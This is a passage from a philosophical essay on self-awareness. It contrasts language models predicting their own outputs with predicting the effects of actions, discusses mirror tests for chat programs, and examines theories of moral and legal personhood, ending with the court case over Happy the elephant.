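Even if these results hold up, most of them concern a different ability from action prediction. Suppose a language model manages a user's files. If the user asks whether it would delete an old report, it has to predict its own output, but if the user asks what deleting the report would do to the folder, it has to predict the effect of an action. The model might correctly predict that it would issue the delete command but not that the command would fail because the file is locked, or it might predict the command's effect correctly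 but be wrong about whether it would issue it. Only predicting the effect is action prediction in the sense that applies to the fly or to Nico. A model that estimates its own confidence is more like the macaques that skipped hard questions.

A language model's knowledge of the command's effect may also be impersonal, because the same command would delete the file whoever issued it. The fly's signal, by contrast, can only concern the fly. A language model can reason about the actions of any number of agents, and it is hard to show that it connects one of them with itself. Like the controller that had "unit 7" on its list, it might have read an accurate description of a model with its own name and never use it to guide its actions.

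One way to look for the connection is to compare how well two models predict the first model's answers after both are given the same examples of those answers. If the second model does as well as the first, the first may have only the information about itself that any observer could get. If the first does better, it has some information about itself that the examples don't provide, though it might use this information without representing itself.

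Oktar, Okur and Turkan (2020) proposed a mirror test for conversational programs that combines the two kinds of prediction. The program exchanges messages with an unknown partner and has to judge whether the partner is someone else, a mimic or itself. A person can act as the mirror by pasting each of the program's messages back to it. Oktar and colleagues suggest that a program that passes must have, or be able to acquire, something like an inner voice.

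That conclusion seems too strong for the simplest version of the test, because a few lines of code could detect an exact echo by comparing each reply with the last message sent. A more revealing test would replace the mirror with a second copy of the program. If the program sends "What is your favourite colour?", a mirror returns the same question, but a copy returns the answer the program itself would probably give. The program only has to predict the effect of sending a message to recognise the mirror, but it has to know how it would answer to recognise the copy, and it would still have to work out that the copy is not itself.

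## What depends on the answer for moral and legal status

Many philosophers have thought that self-awareness gives a creature a special moral status. When an elephant passed the mark test, lawyers used the result to argue that she should leave her zoo. But few people would think it wrong to switch off a robot that passed the same test.

Much of this thinking goes back to the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke. Rowlands quotes Locke's definition of a person as a thinking, intelligent being that "can consider itself the same thinking thing, in different times and places". DeGrazia explains that this awareness of lasting through time makes persons morally accountable. For example, if a woman promised yesterday to return a book, her friend can fairly blame her for keeping it today, because the woman can recognise the promise as her own.

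An agent that predicts its next sensation may not be aware of itself as the same being over time, which is Locke's standard for being a person. Its forward model needs information about the past only where the past still affects the present. An offline model can predict further ahead, but it can predict what will happen to the agent in an hour without representing that agent as the one making the prediction now. Passing the mark test doesn't meet Locke's standard either, because the test concerns only the animal's present body.

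Rowlands distinguishes three meanings of "person". A legal person is one that the law recognises, and a moral person is one with a distinctive moral status. A metaphysical person has certain features, such as those in Locke's definition, regardless of its legal or moral status. An argument that an animal is a person in one sense doesn't show that it is a person in the others.

Two examples help test the arguments. One is a dog that feels pleasure and pain but doesn't recognise itself in a mirror. The other is a robot that feels nothing but has an accurate model of its own body. It uses this model to plan and corrects the model after damage.

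### Whether suffering needs a self

On one view, any creature that can feel pleasure or pain has moral status, meaning its interests count for their own sake. Browning and Veit hold this view and associate it with Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer. They argue that all suffering matters because it matters to the animal that experiences it. On this view, the dog has moral status and the robot doesn't, and giving the robot a better model of itself wouldn't change that, even if it then passed the mark test.

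Browning and Veit argue against the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, who distinguished a sensitive soul, which animals share with people, from a rational soul, which only people have. Someone in this tradition can say that an animal's pain matters less because no rational being experiences it. Browning and Veit reply that this would also exclude some humans. A newborn baby can't consider herself the same thinking thing at different times, but few people would conclude that her pain doesn't matter. A traditionalist might answer that she belongs to a species whose members normally become rational, but then her status depends on her species and not on her own self-awareness.

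Browning and Veit think the most basic bodily self-awareness, the kind closest to action prediction, is unlikely to matter much to questions about suffering. A burnt paw presumably hurts whether or not the dog's brain predicted the contact. They think richer forms of self-awareness may matter in three ways. Animals with these forms might deserve more consideration than other sentient animals. They can also suffer in more ways, for example from boredom, shame or hopelessness. And death may do more harm to an animal that has plans and wants a future.

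Self-awareness can also make suffering easier to bear. A woman at the dentist can tell herself that the pain will be over in ten minutes, which a dog at the vet probably can't do. Self-awareness may therefore add some kinds of suffering and relieve others, so a self-aware animal doesn't necessarily suffer more overall.

Action prediction could still matter indirectly, as evidence that an animal has feelings. DeGrazia reports that Barron and Klein attribute to insects a unified model that separates the effects of their own actions from outside effects, and argue that this model also makes insects conscious. If they are right, evidence of such a model in a bee would be a reason to take seriously the possibility that it feels pain, whether or not it is aware of itself.

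This argument makes the robot a harder case, because an engineer could presumably give it a unified model too. Either the model would be some evidence that the robot feels something, or insects are conscious because of something other than the model. The example stipulates that the robot feels nothing, but someone who built a real one couldn't be sure of that so easily.

### Interests that come with self-awareness

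DeGrazia agrees that sentient animals have an interest in how their lives feel. But he asks what further interests each of his four types of self-awareness brings, rather than whether self-awareness confers full moral status.

| Type of self-awareness | Interest that comes with it |
|---|---|
| Bodily agential | Being able to pursue one's aims |
| Social | Having company and keeping good relationships |
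| Introspective | Keeping an ability that helps with one's aims and relationships |
| Narrative identity | Staying alive to complete the projects that give one's life meaning |

A dog's failure to recognize itself in a mirror makes little difference here. If it wants to fetch a bone from the yard, it has an interest in being free to go there. Some ethical theories would treat this interest as the basis for a right to freedom of movement, while others would weigh it against competing interests. On DeGrazia's account, dogs also have social self-awareness, so people need a very strong reason to isolate one, such as a dangerous infectious disease.

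Death can harm the dog by depriving it of a good future. But DeGrazia thinks that someone with a narrative identity typically loses much more, because she may leave behind a half-finished body of music or a family she hoped to raise. He considers this perhaps the strongest ground for a right to life. Having a narrative identity requires something close to Locke's awareness of oneself over time, which neither predicting the consequences of one's actions nor passing the mark test establishes.

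DeGrazia sets artificial systems aside, but his discussion of agency is relevant to the robot. He leaves open whether being able to pursue one's aims is good in itself or good only because of how it makes one's life feel. If it matters only because of how life feels, the robot has no interest in finishing its route, because success and failure feel like nothing to it. If it is good in itself, the reason for excluding the robot is less obvious, since the robot also chooses actions to reach a goal. One could reply that the robot doesn't care about the goal, but caring seems to require feeling, so this reply again makes sentience the deciding factor.

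### Rowlands on animals as persons

Rowlands argues that many animals are persons, though only in the metaphysical sense. He takes Locke's definition of a person to require a mental life and something that unites it as the life of one being. On the usual interpretation, a person unites her thoughts by reflecting on them and recognising them all as hers, which few if any animals can do.

According to Rowlands, reflection can't be what unites thoughts as one person's. The thoughts "the sky is blue", "it will rain later", "I will take the boat to the island" and "I will go snorkelling early" might all belong to one person, or two people might have two each. A fifth thought, that the other four belong together, doesn't settle the question, because it must also belong to someone. A sixth thought about the first five would have the same problem.

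In pre-reflective self-awareness, a subject is aware of herself without being the object of her experience. This awareness avoids this regress because it is already part of each experience. For example, a dog that sees a ball expects it to look a certain way from the other side, and that expectation involves the dog itself. Rowlands concludes that any animal that experiences a thing as something, such as a ball or a place to sit, has a unified mental life and is a person.

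On this account, an ability much like action prediction helps make the dog a person, but only because it is part of the dog's experience. Even if the robot predicted just as accurately how the ball would look from the other side, it wouldn't be a person, because it has no experiences to unite.

Rowlands's argument against reflection is good, but his alternative has a similar problem. Suppose Ann looks at the sea and Ben looks at the rain, and each experience includes an implicit awareness of its subject. Since both experiences include this awareness, it can't explain why Ann's view of the sea belongs with her swim an hour later rather than with Ben's view of the rain. Expectations are more promising, because what Ann expects to see next connects one view with another. But these expectations may cover only the next few moments, whereas Locke's person can recognise herself after many years.

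Rowlands acknowledges that some philosophers deny that a unified mental life is enough to make someone a person. Even if the dog is a person in his sense, its moral status barely changes. Browning and Veit would count its pain whether or not it is a person, and DeGrazia would still ask whether it had a narrative identity before giving it the strongest right to life.

### The case of Happy the elephant

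Happy, an Asian elephant captured in the wild when she was about a year old, arrived at the Bronx Zoo in New York in 1977. In a study published in 2006, she became the first elephant to pass the mark test. By then the zoo had put down two of her companions, first Grumpy, whom other elephants had badly injured, and later an elephant with liver disease. After the second death, the zoo kept Happy in her own enclosure, next to another elephant.

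In 2018 the Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for some animals, petitioned a New York court for a writ of habeas corpus on Happy's behalf. The writ requires whoever is detaining a person to justify the detention in court. Georgetown Law's *The Elephant in the Room* explains that the group argued Happy's detention was itself unlawful because she had a right to bodily liberty, not that the zoo had broken animal welfare standards. The group asked for her transfer to a sanctuary. The trial judge was very sympathetic, but felt "regrettably" bound by earlier appeal rulings and dismissed the petition.

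In June 2022, New York's highest court upheld the dismissal by five votes to two, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bronx Zoo elephant named Happy isn’t a person, court rules* (2022). In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, Chief Judge Janet DiFiore (2022) wrote for the majority that elephants' capacity for self-awareness was "essentially undisputed". But she held, without relying on the mirror test, that an animal's autonomy, intelligence and emotions don't determine whether it can have the writ, which protects humans because they are human.

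DiFiore also argued that legal rights often go with the ability to bear legal duties, which animals lack. She added that the writ normally leads to immediate release, whereas Happy would only move from one confinement to another. She feared that a ruling for Happy would disrupt farming, medical research and pet ownership, and asked what it would mean for dogs, pigs and chickens.

By this reasoning, neither the dog nor the robot could obtain a writ of habeas corpus, because neither is human. Legal personhood in general doesn't depend on sentience or self-awareness either, since the law treats corporations as persons for some purposes. DiFiore explained that humans act through corporations and that corporations bear legal duties, but that corporations also can't use habeas corpus.

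Judge Wilson, who dissented, gave the mirror result more weight. To show how much scientists had learned about elephants, he cited both that result and experiments at a German zoo, described in 1957, in which elephants anticipated the results of their actions. He also wrote that researchers associate passing the mark test with empathy and altruism, which he thought suggested a level of understanding that "could make suffering particularly acute". Wilson thus treated self-awareness partly as evidence of how much confinement could hurt Happy. Browning and Veit similarly argue that self-awareness can add to the ways an animal suffers.

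The mirror result adds little to this part of his argument. Passing the test is evidence that Happy could recognise her own body, but Wilson was concerned about isolation and lack of space. Research on elephants' social lives is much better evidence that these harm her, and it applies just as well to elephants that fail the test, including the two that failed in Happy's study. Wilson quoted the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argues that an animal deserves consideration for the form of life it leads, not for its likeness to humans.

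Wilson answered the argument about duties by pointing out that young children have rights although they can't bear duties. He also noted that courts had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people whom the law regarded as property. DiFiore called this comparison "odious", though Wilson had stressed that he was not equating the suffering of animals with that of enslaved people. He would have left the decision on Happy's transfer to a trial court, which would hold a hearing and weigh the harm of her confinement against its value, taking into account the zoo experts' evidence that she was healthy and a move might harm her.

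Judge Rivera, the other dissenter, would have granted the writ. She based the right to liberty on autonomy, which an expert witness had defined as directing one's behaviour by an internal cognitive process rather than by reflex. DiFiore objected that Rivera had not defined autonomy herself and that the term could apply to a vast number of species. Read literally, the expert's definition might cover the robot, which uses its self-model to choose what to do. But Rivera also described Happy as a sentient being who feels and understands, which the robot is not.

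The court refused to rehear the case later in 2022, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center (2022). By then, the Nonhuman Rights Project was pursuing a similar case in California, as the Los Angeles Times had reported in June. Courts in other countries have been more receptive. In Argentina, an orangutan named Sandra won recognition as a person, which led to her move from a zoo to a sanctuary, according to Browning and Veit.

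Rivera also quoted a 2020 judgment in which the chief justice of Pakistan's Islamabad High Court criticised keeping an elephant in isolation. He reasoned that animals are sentient and that each has a right to live in surroundings that meet its behavioural, social and physiological needs. Under that rule, Happy would have had the same right even if she had never touched the mark in the mirror test.
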